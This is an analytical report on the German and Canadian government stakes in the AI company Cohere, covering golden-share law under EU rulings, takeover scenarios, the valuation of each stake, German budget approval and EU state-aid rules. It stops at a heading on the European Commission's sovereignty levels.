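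Technically, much of this would transfer to Cohere. Canadian law allows the same kind of special share class, and the U.S. Steel list of headquarters, jobs and investment closely resembles the subjects that the German ministry named. But Germany's bargaining position is different from that of the United States, which was dealing with a company under its own law and could have forbidden the purchase altogether. Germany would be asking for a say in a company that is based in Canada and subject to Canadian courts, and whose largest public investor is Canadian. Canada can also review investments by foreign states in Canadian companies, so Germany might need Ottawa to accept its veto over Cohere's future. Ottawa probably would, given how closely the two governments have worked together, but it might object to a veto that could be used against Canada's own plans for the company.

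The other owners also matter more in Cohere's case than in U.S. Steel's. Nippon owns all the ordinary shares in U.S. Steel and accepted the U.S. government's terms to get the company. Cohere has many investors who hope to sell their shares one day, and a German veto would deter some buyers and lead others to offer less. Those investors would have good reason to insist that Germany be able to veto only a few decisions, and only within set deadlines.

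### What the Volkswagen rulings allow

European law restricts such powers more than American law does. The EU treaties forbid restrictions on the free movement of capital. The EU Court of Justice has struck down a series of golden shares because they discourage investors from other countries, and Germany lost the best-known of these cases.

A 1960 law barred any Volkswagen shareholder from casting more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. The law also required more than 80% of the votes for important resolutions, where German company law normally requires 75%, so the state of Lower Saxony could block them with its stake of about 20%. The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they each owned at least one share.

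In October 2007 the Court ruled against the board seats and against the combination of the voting cap with the higher majority. It held that these rules gave public authorities more influence than their investment justified, and that investors have less reason to buy shares if they can't gain influence to match their stake. Germany argued that the law protected workers and small shareholders. The Court accepted that such aims can justify a restriction but found that Germany had not shown why these rules were necessary.

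Germany then repealed the voting cap and the board seats but kept the 80% majority. The European Commission went back to court and asked for fines of more than €280,000 a day. It lost in October 2013 because the Court read its earlier judgment as condemning only the combination of the cap and the majority, which Germany had ended by removing the cap. The judges decided only that Germany had carried out the first judgment, although the 2013 ruling is sometimes taken as approval of Lower Saxony's blocking power.

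A one-euro share with a veto looks like what the Court objected to in 2007, because it gives the government influence with almost no investment. But the Volkswagen rules were an act of parliament, while the Cohere rights come from an agreement with a private company whose owners could have refused, and private investors often negotiate vetoes. However, in 2006 the Court ruled against special shares that the Dutch state held in the telecoms company KPN and the postal company TPG, even though the rights were in the companies' articles rather than a statute. The Dutch state had arranged those rights itself when it privatised the companies. Germany never owned Cohere, which helps its case, but if the government demanded the share in return for approving the purchase of Aleph Alpha, a court might see that as an exercise of public power.

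Cohere's incorporation in Canada weakens the link to EU law but does not remove it. The treaty protects capital moving between EU countries and between the EU and the rest of the world. A French pension fund that buys shares in Toronto is moving capital out of the EU and could in principle complain that a German veto makes the shares less attractive. When an American company buys the same shares from a Canadian, no capital enters or leaves the EU, so the company probably has no grounds for complaint under the treaty. If the special share is in the German subsidiary, the Volkswagen rulings apply much more directly.

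If a case arose, the purpose of the veto would matter a great deal. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a Belgian golden share in 2002 because it protected the gas supply, covered specific assets, and let the minister object only within a set time and subject to review by a court. The Court has been far less willing to accept economic aims. Jobs and investment are the benefits the German government can most easily advertise at home, but they would be the weakest grounds for a veto. Keeping essential government systems running in a crisis would be a much stronger justification.

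### An American bid for Cohere

Suppose that in 2028 a large American cloud company offers $30 billion for Cohere, 50% more than the roughly $20 billion at which newspapers valued the combined company, and owners of 95% of the shares want to accept. An ordinary share for which Germany paid one euro would then sell for about €1.50. Germany's rights would determine what else it could get.

If the articles of the Toronto parent forbid a change of control without German consent, the government can refuse consent and a court can stop the transfer. More likely, the government would negotiate. It could ask for the Heidelberg centre to stay open for ten years, for a copy of the models to remain on European servers under European control, or for the right to keep using the models if an American court ordered the new owner to stop supplying Germany. The buyer would have $30 billion at stake and a deadline,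 so it might concede a lot.

A buyer could get around even a firm veto. It could take 40% of the shares and a long-term supply contract, which would give it most of the influence without formal control. It could also hire Cohere's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American AI company Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models, while Inflection continued to exist. A German veto over a sale would not block a deal like that unless it also covered licences, and no shareholder can forbid engineers to resign. The veto would also give little protection if Cohere ran out of money. A Canadian court can approve the sale of an insolvent company's business without a shareholders' vote, and by then Cohere may have to close if it isn't sold to an American owner.

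If Germany has only Cohere's promise to keep jobs, research and investment in the country, that promise doesn't stop the sale, because the sellers are the shareholders, who promised nothing. Cohere remains bound after the sale, so its new American owner has to honour the commitments, pay to be released from them or risk a lawsuit. If the agreement runs for ten years and carries a heavy penalty, Germany might keep its research centre, but its supplier would still be American-owned and subject to the American courts that Germany wanted to avoid. A change-of-control clause would make the promise stronger, and might let the government end its contracts without penalty and keep the models it was using.

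Without a veto or an enforceable promise, Germany would have to rely on general law and its importance as a customer to influence a sale of Cohere. Investment screening would still apply because a buyer of Cohere would also acquire its German subsidiary, but the ministry could intervene only on grounds of public order or security. Berlin could also threaten to move its business elsewhere, though the effect on a buyer would depend on how large a customer Germany has become by 2028. Canada might well block the sale for its own reasons, but Ottawa would then be making a decision that the German government wanted a say in.

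The published facts fit the middle case best, because the only terms the ministry has confirmed are promises by the company. *Der Spiegel*'s report, *1-Euro-Beteiligung*, suggests stronger rights. Its headline refers to "great influence" for a symbolic price, which would be an exaggeration if the government had only those promises.

### Do any of the rights concern the safety of the models?

Nobody has reported that Germany can test Cohere's models before release, demand a report when one fails dangerously, or block a release. Research commitments could include safety research, but nothing suggests that they must.

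An essay from Cohere's side on its work with governments, which Fortune (2026) published in June, sets a more demanding standard for sovereignty. It complains that people often treat sovereignty as "branding and marketing" and proposes three tests of it. The first is control over the quality and governance of the model, since many providers update their models on a schedule their customers can't influence. The German guarantees also mention governance, but as far as anyone has disclosed, they concern governance of the company rather than the model. A government with a veto over Cohere's sale could still find that an update had changed how Cohere's models answer questions about tax law.

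If the parties agreed, Cohere's articles could require the company to notify the government of serious incidents, or to get the government's consent before giving its most capable models to a foreign military. Such terms would usually fit better in a purchase contract, because a ministry knows which version of a model it is using and can insist on testing the next one before it goes live. The EU's AI Act also imposes some safety duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and these apply whether or not Germany owns a share.

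## What did Canada get for its investment in Cohere?

Canada gets about 4.5% of Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion, along with a list of commitments from the company, two of which include numbers and deadlines. It may also get a board seat, a veto or other powers, but neither side has publicly disclosed any such powers.

### The Series E investors

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, announced the investment on 29 October 2026 at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, during a summit between Canada and the EU. Cohere announced the first close of its Series E the same day. The round had grown since September, when the *Globe and Mail* reported that Cohere was in talks to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion from the Canadian government and existing backers (McLauchlan, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, 2026). Cohere now wants C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion.

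Schwarz Group leads the round with US$600 million, the dollar equivalent of the €500 million it promised in April, according to *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026). The new investors are the Canadian government, Bullhound Capital and Bell Ventures, the investment arm of the Canadian telecoms company Bell. The chipmaker Nvidia, the Montréal firm Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, already owned shares in Cohere.

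Canada could invest up to nearly twice as much as Schwarz, but the German retailer, as lead investor, may have set the price Canada pays per share. Carney said the government was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside the private investors, which suggests that it accepted the same price.

Cohere declined to disclose how much of the C$7 billion investors have committed, but its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Taken literally, that means more than C$3.5 billion. Canada and Schwarz account for about C$2.4 billion, so if Chadwick is right, the other investors have committed more than C$1 billion.

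Trinh wrote on 1 November that Canada had acquired an ownership stake, but the prime minister's office called the investment "planned" and said the money would come in stages. Canada may so far own only a small part of its 4.5% stake, or none of it.

### Two valuations that agree

Bloomberg valued Cohere at US$20.5 billion before the new investment. News reports also cite Cohere's own figure of C$35.7 billion, which is what the company would be worth after raising the full C$7 billion.

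Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converts Canada's C$1.6 billion to about US$1.14 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar. At that rate:

- Cohere's figure in US dollars = C$35.7 billion ÷ 1.40 = US$25.5 billion
- Bloomberg's figure plus the new money = US$20.5 billion + US$5 billion = US$25.5 billion
- Canada's share = C$1.6 billion ÷ C$35.7 billion = 4.5%

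The government has not published a percentage, so the 4.5% is a calculation. If Cohere raised only C$5 billion, it would be worth C$33.7 billion after the round and Canada would own 4.7%. If Canada paid only half its maximum and other investors made up the difference, Canada would own 2.2%. The calculation assumes Canada pays the same price at every stage.

The merger with Aleph Alpha had not closed when Cohere announced the round, and it is unclear whether the US$20.5 billion valuation already includes the shares promised to Aleph Alpha's owners. If it doesn't, and *Handelsblatt* is right that those owners will get about 10% of the combined company, Cohere would have to issue them new shares worth about US$2.3 billion, which would reduce Canada's stake to about 4.1%.

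Schwarz could end up with nearly as much of Cohere as Canada. Its US$600 million would buy about 2.4% at the round's price, if all of it goes into shares, and its old stake of around 20% in Aleph Alpha would add about 1.6%, for a total of about 4%. Cohere will therefore have a substantial German shareholder whatever the German government decides, but Schwarz is a private company with no duty to vote as the government would like.

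The price was high compared with Cohere's earlier valuation. CP24's *Ottawa signs agreement with Toronto based artificial intelligence company* (2025) put that valuation at US$6.8 billion in August 2025, about a third of the new pre-money figure. Adding Aleph Alpha may explain some of the increase, but only about US$2 billion of it at the reported terms.

### What Cohere promised

The fullest public account of the terms is a news release, Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere has to:

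- create at least 1,000 new, high-paying technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- keep its Canadian incorporation and Canadian headquarters
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates
- continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Cohere and Aleph Alpha together will employ a little over 1,000 people, so meeting the jobs target for Canada alone would roughly double their workforce. The computing target commits Cohere to spending slightly more than Canada's whole investment on Canadian data centres or the chips inside them.

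Canada had already paid for some of Cohere's computing. It announced C$240 million for this in December 2024, and Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) predicted that the money would attract billions in private investment. The new computing promise includes the word "additional", so the C$1.7 billion should come on top of whatever the earlier money financed. But the release gives no starting date or baseline for that figure or for the 1,000 "new" jobs.

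The research promise does not specify a sum, so a few internships and a joint project with a university might satisfy it. The safety promise just continues existing work, but it is the only published term in either country's deal about model safety.

Press reports give figures that seem to contradict this list. The "about $1.2bn" for computing that Dina reported is the same promise as the C$1.7 billion, in US dollars. Trinh reported Cohere's own plan to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, which covers more than the computing promise and runs a year longer. The C$1.7 billion is probably part of that plan, which would leave C$2.3 billion for research and other infrastructure. Trinh did not report where Cohere would spend the C$4 billion, so some of it might go to Germany.

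The jobs figures are harder to reconcile. The headline of MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) gives 1,500, but the government's list gives 1,000. The larger figure could include sales and office staff, or extend to 2031 like the C$4 billion. Either way, 1,000 is the safer figure because it is the only one the government has linked to its funding.

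### What Canada can do if Cohere breaks its promises

According to the prime minister's release, Canada will pay in stages, with "regular reporting on progress", to hold the company accountable. The release does not set out the stages or state that Canada may withhold a payment if Cohere falls behind, although that would normally be the reason for paying in stages. Suppose Canada pays C$400 million a year for four years and Cohere has to create 250 jobs before each new payment. If Cohere created only 100 in the second year, the government could withhold the third C$400 million until the company caught up.

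Canada's leverage from withholding money shrinks with each payment. The targets run to 2030, so if Canada finishes paying in 2028, it will have nothing left to withhold when the results come in. It could still sue or publicly embarrass the company. Withholding money would also reduce the value of the shares Canada has bought, since a company that has missed its hiring target may already be short of cash.

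Politics also makes a tough response less likely. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called Cohere a "poster child" for the kind of stake the government wants to take (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). After that praise, the government would find it awkward to announce two years later that Cohere had broken its promises, and easier to extend the deadline.

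A 4.5% stake gives Canada little power by itself. Canadian company law generally lets holders of 5% of the voting shares require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting, and Canada would fall just short. BDC, the state development bank that invested in Cohere in 2025, might supply the other 0.5%, but the two could still be outvoted at the meeting.

Canada might have more influence within the Series E. Investors in a round often get their own class or series of shares, and the company may need the consent of holders of a majority of those shares before, for example, selling new shares that rank ahead of them. If the Series E is fully subscribed, Canada would hold about 23% of it, the largest known share. It would still need other investors' votes to reach a majority, and nobody has published the voting rules.

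Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that manages federal shareholdings, negotiated the deal. It declined to disclose the terms, according to *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026). Opposition politicians have asked how much of Cohere Canada will own, what say it will have, and what happens if the owners sell the company. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) reported that venture capitalists were still asking which milestones Cohere has to meet and what control the government gets. The same article described the deal as probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company.

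The published terms also do not prevent a foreign takeover of Cohere, although the government says losing AI companies is its greatest worry. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, presents equity stakes as a way to keep AI companies in Canada, and mentions the chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent as the kind of loss the government wants to avoid. The terms include a promise to keep Cohere's incorporation and headquarters in Canada, but an American owner could leave the registered office and the chief executive in Toronto and comply with every term. To prevent a sale, Canada would need a veto it has not disclosed, or its general power to review foreign takeovers, which it had before it invested.

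### Canada's terms and Germany's

| | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to C$1.6 billion, in stages | €1, with a larger investment under review |
| Share of the company | About 4.5% if Canada pays in full (calculated) | Practically none |
| Headquarters | Cohere keeps its Canadian incorporation and headquarters | Cohere plans a second headquarters in Berlin, but the ministry has not listed it as a guarantee |
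| Jobs | At least 1,000 new technical jobs by 2030 | Cohere will secure jobs; no number published |
| Research | Partnerships and openings for students and graduates; no sum published | Cohere will secure research and development; no sum published |
| Other investment | At least C$1.7 billion for computing by 2030 | Cohere will secure investment; no sum published |
| Known powers | Regular progress reports; perhaps a right to withhold later payments | Special rights, according to *Der Spiegel*; content undisclosed |

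Canada has published targets for Cohere but no powers over it, whereas only powers have been reported for Germany. This may be partly because the two governments had different leverage. A government that still owes a company hundreds of millions can tie each payment to a number of jobs. Germany has only one euro to withhold, so any promises Cohere made to it carry little weight unless they are backed by legal rights or Germany's importance as a customer. Germany may also have obtained targets and kept them confidential, but governments usually like to announce job figures.

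### Where the two governments could want the same thing

In a speech that Trinh quoted, Carney promised AI "built in Canada for the benefit of Canadians". Four weeks later, the German digital ministry told reporters about jobs and research in Germany. Cohere can probably satisfy both governments as long as it grows fast, but it would have trouble doing so if it grew more slowly than planned.

Suppose Cohere expects to add 2,000 technical staff by 2030, with 1,000 in Canada and the rest in Germany and its other locations. If sales disappoint and it can afford only 1,100, its promise to Canada would account for 1,000 of them, leaving 100 for everywhere else. Germany would have little to complain about under a promise to "secure" existing jobs, because the research centre would stop growing but nobody in Heidelberg would have been dismissed.

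Moving existing jobs would be worse for Germany. If Cohere moved 40 research jobs from Heidelberg to Toronto, it might be able to count them as new Canadian technical jobs. The published Canadian terms don't exclude this, and a careful German negotiator would have asked for a clause ruling it out. Samuel Weinbach, who is due to become chief research officer when the merger closes, could resist such a move, but Cohere would have a financial reason to make it.

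The computing used to run models is easier to divide between the two countries. One copy of a model can serve a German ministry from STACKIT's servers in Europe while another serves a Canadian ministry from Ontario. But developers usually train a large model in one place, or a few, with thousands of chips working together, and the C$1.7 billion commitment makes Canada the likely place. German researchers could still use those machines over a network, but if the German government wants Cohere's most capable models trained in Germany, it will probably have to contribute its own money.

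Intellectual property may be the mildest conflict, although it looks like the most serious, because both countries can have a copy of the same model, which is not true of a factory or a researcher. But they can't both have the final say over who else gets it. Canada might want to stop Cohere from licensing a model to a company that Germany considers harmless, or the reverse. The published Canadian list contains nothing on intellectual property, and the German ministry has not mentioned it. Tax law gives Germany some protection. It doesn't prevent a German subsidiary from transferring valuable technology or a whole research function to its foreign parent, but it makes the transfer expensive, because the subsidiary generally has to pay tax as if it had sold the asset at the market price.

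If an American company bid for Cohere, the Canadian and German governments would mostly be on the same side, but a German bid would divide them. If Schwarz, or a larger German software company, offered to buy all of Cohere in 2029, Berlin might welcome the offer as a gain for European sovereignty, while Ottawa would see its national champion moving abroad after Canadian taxpayers had paid for its growth.

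No published term determines which government prevails in any of these cases, and the declaration that the two countries signed in February doesn't mention Cohere. If both governments have vetoes in Cohere's articles, a plan needs the approval of both. That would protect what each country already has, but it would not determine where the next 500 researchers work.

Cohere's managers would make that choice, presumably by comparing the consequences of breaking each promise. Missing the Canadian target could delay hundreds of millions of dollars if Canada still has payments to make. Disappointing Germany could lose Cohere government contracts and perhaps bring a penalty, if the unpublished guarantees contain one. On the terms published so far, the managers would usually put Canada first. Canada also has an advantage because its company law and courts govern the parent company. Germany could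 change the balance by getting a numerical target and a deadline of its own, and the obvious time to ask for them would be during its review of a larger investment.

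## What would a larger German stake cost, and who would have to approve it?

At Cohere's latest valuation, Germany would pay about €1.2 billion for 5% of the company and about €2.6 billion for 10%. The finance ministry would have to agree, and the Bundestag would probably have to provide the money. The European Commission could also object if Germany paid more than a private investor would.

### What is known about the larger stake

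The government has announced neither an amount nor a timetable. *1-Euro-Beteiligung* describes the stake under review as significantly larger than the one-euro stake, which gives little indication of its size. It also mentions the federal budget in connection with the larger stake, which could mean that the government has already set money aside or that it still has to find it.

The news came awkwardly late in the 2027 budget process. The Bundestag's budget committee had adopted the budget on 13 November (Bundestag, *Ausschuss beschließt Bundeshaushalt 2027*, 2026), and the final vote followed on 27 November, one day after *Der Spiegel* published its report. The budget plans €555.94 billion in spending (Hausding, *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant*, 2026), so the federal government as a whole could easily afford 5% of Cohere.

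The digital ministry could not pay for a larger stake alone. Its regular budget for 2027 is €1.52 billion, about €72 million more than the government first proposed, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). Even if all €72 million went to Cohere, it would buy only 0.3% of the company. The ministry can spend another €3.75 billion from the government's special fund for infrastructure, but most of its money will go to broadband and to digitising public administration, according to Menhard's *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* (2026).

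Menhard found that only three of the more than 80 lines in the ministry's regular budget mention AI. The ministry told the press that it has €80 million for AI applications in business and public administration. Some AI money is in lines that also fund other things, so a small sum for Cohere could go unnoticed, but a billion euros would be hard to hide in a budget of €1.52 billion. If the money is already in the 2027 budget, it is more likely to be in another ministry's section or in the general section that the finance ministry runs.

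### What different stakes would cost

Cohere will be worth US$25.5 billion if its Series E raises the full C$7 billion. The financial site finanzen.net showed the euro at US$1.0972 alongside *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, which makes that about €23.2 billion. Suppose Cohere then creates additional shares and sells them to Germany at the same price. Germany's money adds to the value of the company, so the sum for a stake of size x is:

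- x = payment ÷ (€23.2 billion + payment)
- payment = x ÷ (1 − x) × €23.2 billion
- for a 10% stake: 0.1 ÷ 0.9 × €23.2 billion = €2.6 billion

Germany would pay slightly less for the same percentage if it joined the Series E, because its money would be part of the C$7 billion and Cohere would not have to create shares beyond those it already plans to sell. The price per share would be the same, but Germany would need fewer shares. It would also need fewer if it bought from existing owners, since that creates no new shares.

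| Stake | New shares on top of a full Series E | Within the Series E, or from existing owners at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1.22 billion | €1.16 billion |
| 10% | €2.58 billion | €2.32 billion |
| 25.1% | €7.79 billion | €5.83 billion (existing owners only) |
| 33.4% | €11.66 billion | €7.76 billion (existing owners only) |

Matching Canada's C$1.6 billion would cost Germany about €1.04 billion. That would buy 4.5% of Cohere, the same share as Canada's money, if it were part of the round, or 4.3% if it were added on top of the round.

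The Series E shares total just under 20% of Cohere, so Germany could not get 25.1% in that round. Even 10% would take slightly more than half the round, and Cohere's finance chief said in October that investors had committed most of it at the first close. Unless Cohere raises its target, Germany could probably get 5% in the round but not 10%.

Germany would need more than a third of Cohere's votes to be sure of blocking the company's most important decisions, because Canadian law requires a two-thirds majority for them. German governments like stakes of 25.1% because German company law requires a 75% majority for such decisions, but a stake of that size wouldn't guarantee a veto at Cohere. Buying more than a third of the votes would cost up to €11.7 billion, while a special share could give Germany the same veto for one euro. It therefore makes little sense to spend billions just to get a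 veto. The better reasons for a large stake are to finance Cohere's growth, to share in its profits, or to have money to withhold if the company breaks its promises.

Buying from existing owners would not help with the first of these, because the money would go to the sellers. Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, held 28% of his company in late 2025. If he kept all of it, he would own a little over 2% of the combined company after the Series E, on the terms *Handelsblatt* reported. Germany could buy his shares for about €500 million at the round's price, and possibly for less if they are ordinary shares. But the minister would have to explain why the money went to a founder who had left rather than to researchers in Heidelberg.

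Sums of this size are not unusual for the current government. In June 2026 it confirmed that it wanted 40% of the tank maker KNDS (*Offiziell*, 2026). *Bericht: Staat zahlt bis zu 7,2 Milliarden Euro für KNDS-Einstieg* (2026) put the cost at up to €7.2 billion, less than the price of 25.1% of Cohere in new shares. In November, *Bericht: Bund plant Milliarden-Beteiligung am Atomkonzern Urenco* (2026) reported that the government also planned to buy a third of the nuclear fuel company Urenco for geostrategic reasons.

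France already owns a large part of KNDS, and Britain and the Netherlands own large parts of Urenco. If the German government wants an equal footing with Canada in Cohere, it would need to spend about €1 billion. That motive is a guess, but it gives a more plausible figure than €7.8 billion.

### Where the money could come from

The most direct way to buy a larger stake is through the federal budget. The ministry responsible for the stake would propose the purchase, and the finance ministry would have to consent under section 65 of the Federal Budget Code, as it reportedly did for the one-euro share. The purchase would also need a line in the budget, which only the Bundestag can approve.

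The budget committee goes through the government's draft budget line by line and settles most of the changes before the full Bundestag votes. It can also block a line, which means the government can't spend the money until it comes back to the committee with a specific plan. A block would suit a stake the government is still reviewing, because parliament could set aside money for 2027 without agreeing to a price. If Germany wanted to pay over several years, as Canada is doing, the budget would also have to authorise the commitments for later years.

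If the 2027 budget contains no money for Cohere, the government has few ways to add it. The constitution lets the finance minister approve spending outside the budget if the need is unforeseen and unavoidable. But the day before the Bundestag passed the budget, the digital ministry confirmed that the government was reviewing a stake in Cohere, so it would be hard to call the need unforeseen. The government could instead propose a supplementary budget, which the full Bundestag would have to vote on. According to *Bundestag beschließt Haushalt* (2026), 316 members voted for the 2027 budget, just over half of the Bundestag's 630 seats, so the coalition may have few votes to spare for a controversial purchase. The government could also wait for the 2028 budget, but the Series E might be over by then.

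Buying shares in Cohere, unlike giving it a grant, would not count toward the constitution's limit on federal borrowing, known as the debt brake, because the government would be exchanging cash for an asset of similar value. The government would still have to borrow the money and pay interest on it.

The federal government could also buy shares through KfW, a development bank it owns jointly with the German states. It can instruct KfW to carry out a transaction in which the country has an interest, as it did to buy stakes in the vaccine developer CureVac and the defence electronics company Hensoldt. The government chooses the investment, and KfW raises the money and holds the shares. The federal budget normally protects the bank against losses, so parliament still has a say, though less directly than if the ministry bought the shares itself. KfW could act sooner than a supplementary budget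 would allow, which may matter if Germany wants to join the Series E before it closes.

The third possibility is a public investment fund. The best known is the Deutschlandfonds, which the government launched in December 2025 with about €30 billion in public money and guarantees. It is a collection of loans, guarantees and investments rather than a single fund, with many of them run by KfW, and is meant to attract private capital. Germany also has public venture capital funds, whose managers choose companies under the funds' own rules. The Bundestag decides how much money these funds get but doesn't vote on each company. They mostly invest tens of millions of euros or less at a time, and often only in companies based in Germany. Such a fund could perhaps buy a fraction of a percent of Cohere, but for a 5% stake the government would have to change the rules or use KfW.

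The KNDS purchase suggests that the budget committee will vote on any stake worth billions. The government confirmed its plan on Monday 22 June and sent the committee's members confidential papers on the cost. By the end of that week, the committee had approved the purchase, according to dpa-AFX's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Einstieg des Bundes bei KNDS* (2026). The committee could approve a larger stake in Cohere just as quickly once the government has a price, and the public might first learn that price from leaked committee papers.

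Besides approval in Berlin, a larger stake would require Cohere's directors to agree to issue the shares. Existing investors might have a right to buy some of them first, and Canada could review the purchase.

### When a state investment counts as aid

EU law generally forbids member states from helping companies in ways that distort competition, unless the European Commission approves. A state investment counts as aid if it meets all of these conditions:

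- The money comes from the state, and the state decided to spend it.
- It gives a company an advantage that the company could not have got on the market.
- It favours particular companies or industries.
- It distorts or threatens to distort competition and affects trade between EU countries.

An investment in Cohere would meet three of the four conditions for EU state aid with little dispute. The money would be public even if it came through KfW, because the bank would be acting on the government's instructions. The investment would favour a single company. Cohere also competes in several EU countries with suppliers such as the French company Mistral, so this condition would be met even though its head office is in Toronto.

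So the outcome depends on whether Cohere would get an advantage. To decide this, the Commission and the EU courts ask whether a private investor of similar size would have made the same investment on the same terms. If Germany paid €1 billion for shares that such an investor would buy for €800 million, the extra €200 million would be aid. There would be no aid if it paid €800 million, however much the money helped Cohere.

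Under the test, the government can't justify a higher price by citing research jobs in Heidelberg or Germany's digital sovereignty, because a private investor gets nothing from either. It has to assess the expected return before it invests. An investor who wants 15% a year for five years would need Cohere's value to double from US$25.5 billion to about US$51 billion, or to grow even more if later funding rounds dilute the investor's stake. The government would need a business plan that makes such growth credible.

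A state can avoid much of this argument by investing alongside private investors. The Commission will normally accept that the state paid a market price if private investors buy the same shares at the same time and price, take the same risk and put in a significant part of the money. The private investors must also be in a comparable position to the state, because someone who already owns part of the company, or who will earn money from it in another way, may accept a price that an outsider would refuse.

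### Would a stake in Cohere pass the test?

A purchase within the Series E would have the best chance. Mukherjee and Ersen reported in April that Schwarz Group had committed US$600 million, and other private investors have put in more than C$1 billion if the finance chief's account is right. If Germany put in as much as Canada, the two governments would provide about 46% of a full round and private investors the rest.

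The participation of some of those private investors is weak evidence, though. Schwarz was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha and hopes that Cohere will bring customers to its cloud service. Nvidia makes the chips on which companies such as Cohere train their models, so it may recover part of its investment through sales. Inovia and Prosperity7 already owned shares whose value depends on the success of the round. Canada is investing partly for reasons of industrial policy, despite what it says about commercial terms. Bullhound Capital, a new investor in Cohere, is probably the best comparison, but the size of its investment is not public.

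The terms matter as much as the price. Schwarz's "structured financing" may include a right to get its money back first. If Germany paid the same price for shares without that right, it would get a worse deal than Schwarz, and the difference could count as aid. Any special rights attached to Germany's shares would make a finding of aid less likely, because Cohere would be giving up more for the same money.

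The current price, which investors agreed on in or before October 2026, could also be out of date by the time Germany bought. If Germany bought in the summer of 2027, after Cohere had missed its sales targets or a competitor had released a much better and cheaper model, the October price would be weak evidence of what Cohere was worth.

Buying shares beyond the Series E would be harder to defend, especially if Germany were the only buyer. A 25.1% stake would cost €7.8 billion, far more than the roughly €4.6 billion that all the Series E investors together are supposed to provide. The private investors' willingness to buy about 15% of the company together would not show that one of them would have bought a further quarter at the same price. Germany would need an independent valuation, and the Commission would probably examine it closely. If Germany bought existing shares and overpaid, the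 sellers would receive the advantage and might have to repay it.

The tank maker KNDS is a poor guide to how Germany could increase its stake in Cohere. The EU treaties let member states take measures to protect their security interests in arms production, which gives the government more freedom with KNDS. Cohere has defence customers but sells most of its software for civilian work, so Germany could not easily rely on the same exception.

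If the investment did count as aid, the government would have to notify the Commission and wait for a decision before paying. The Commission has two months for a first examination once it has all the information, and an in-depth investigation can take well over a year. It can approve aid that serves a common European interest or develops an industry without harming competition too much. Its simplified rules for investments in young companies mostly cover smaller companies and far smaller sums, so a billion euros for Cohere would need an individual decision.

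Cohere would be taking a risk if Germany invested before the Commission had reviewed the deal. If the Commission later found that the investment was illegal aid and could not approve it, Germany would have to recover the money from Cohere with interest. The Commission can order recovery of aid granted up to ten years earlier. A competitor such as Mistral could complain to the Commission or ask a German court to stop the payment. The government might therefore notify the Commission of the investment even if it believed it was paying a market price.

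Canada's C$1.6 billion is not state aid under EU rules, which cover only aid from member states. But a separate EU regulation on subsidies from other countries may require Cohere to declare the money when it bids for very large public contracts in Europe. Cohere could well make such bids if its business with governments grows as planned.

### Does the one-euro share raise the same question?

The one-euro share almost certainly involves no state aid, because Cohere receives only one euro and EU rules generally allow a member state to give a company up to €300,000 over three years without asking the Commission. If the share carries a veto, Cohere has given Germany something valuable for one euro, which disadvantages the company. Such a share is more likely to raise legal problems under the rules on the free movement of capital.

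That would change if the government had promised Cohere something in return. A loan guarantee could be aid, and so could a contract to buy Cohere's software above the market price. Nobody has reported such a promise. The government's reported offer to become a key customer would not normally count as aid if it bought at market prices after an open competition.

The Commission can treat several measures as one if they are close together in time and serve the same purpose. If Germany bought a large stake a few months after the one-euro share, the Commission might assess both together. This would probably help Germany, which could argue that it had paid its billion euros for both the shares and the special rights. It would hurt Germany only if it had paid extra for rights that a government values but no private investor would pay for.

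## Would Cohere count as a sovereign supplier under European rules?

Europe has no binding definition of a sovereign AI supplier yet. Under a law that the European Commission proposed in June 2026, Cohere's German business could probably qualify for the second of four levels of sovereignty. It could reach the third only if the Commission recognised Canada as a trusted country, and it could not reach the fourth. Germany's one-euro share would make very little difference. Cohere's models might still be used for more sensitive work through a German cloud provider, because the bill grades the cloud service and not the model.

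### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Suppliers and politicians use "sovereign" in at least four senses: where the data and computers are, who operates them, who owns the supplier, and which country's courts can give it orders. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt and local staff is sovereign in only the first two senses.

Cohere does well on location. Customers can run its models privately, and STACKIT, the Schwarz cloud service that is to host its sovereign offering, has its data centres in Germany and Austria. Who operates the system depends on the contract. Schwarz's staff would run the servers and Cohere's Heidelberg staff could look after the model, but if engineers in Toronto can log in to fix a fault, the service is partly run from Canada.

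Cohere fails any test that requires a European owner. Its existing shareholders are to get about 90% of the combined company, and Schwarz, the largest known EU investor, would hold only about 4%.

The courts are the most complicated of the four. Canadian courts can give orders to the parent company in Toronto, and American courts probably can too, because Cohere has offices in the United States. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider within American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid legal order, even if the data are stored in Germany. An office in San Francisco may well bring Cohere under the Act, but Nvidia's stake does not, because jurisdiction doesn't depend on the nationality of shareholders. In 2022, Canada and the United States announced talks on an agreement that would let the police of each country demand data directly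 from companies in the other.

### The four levels in the Commission's bill

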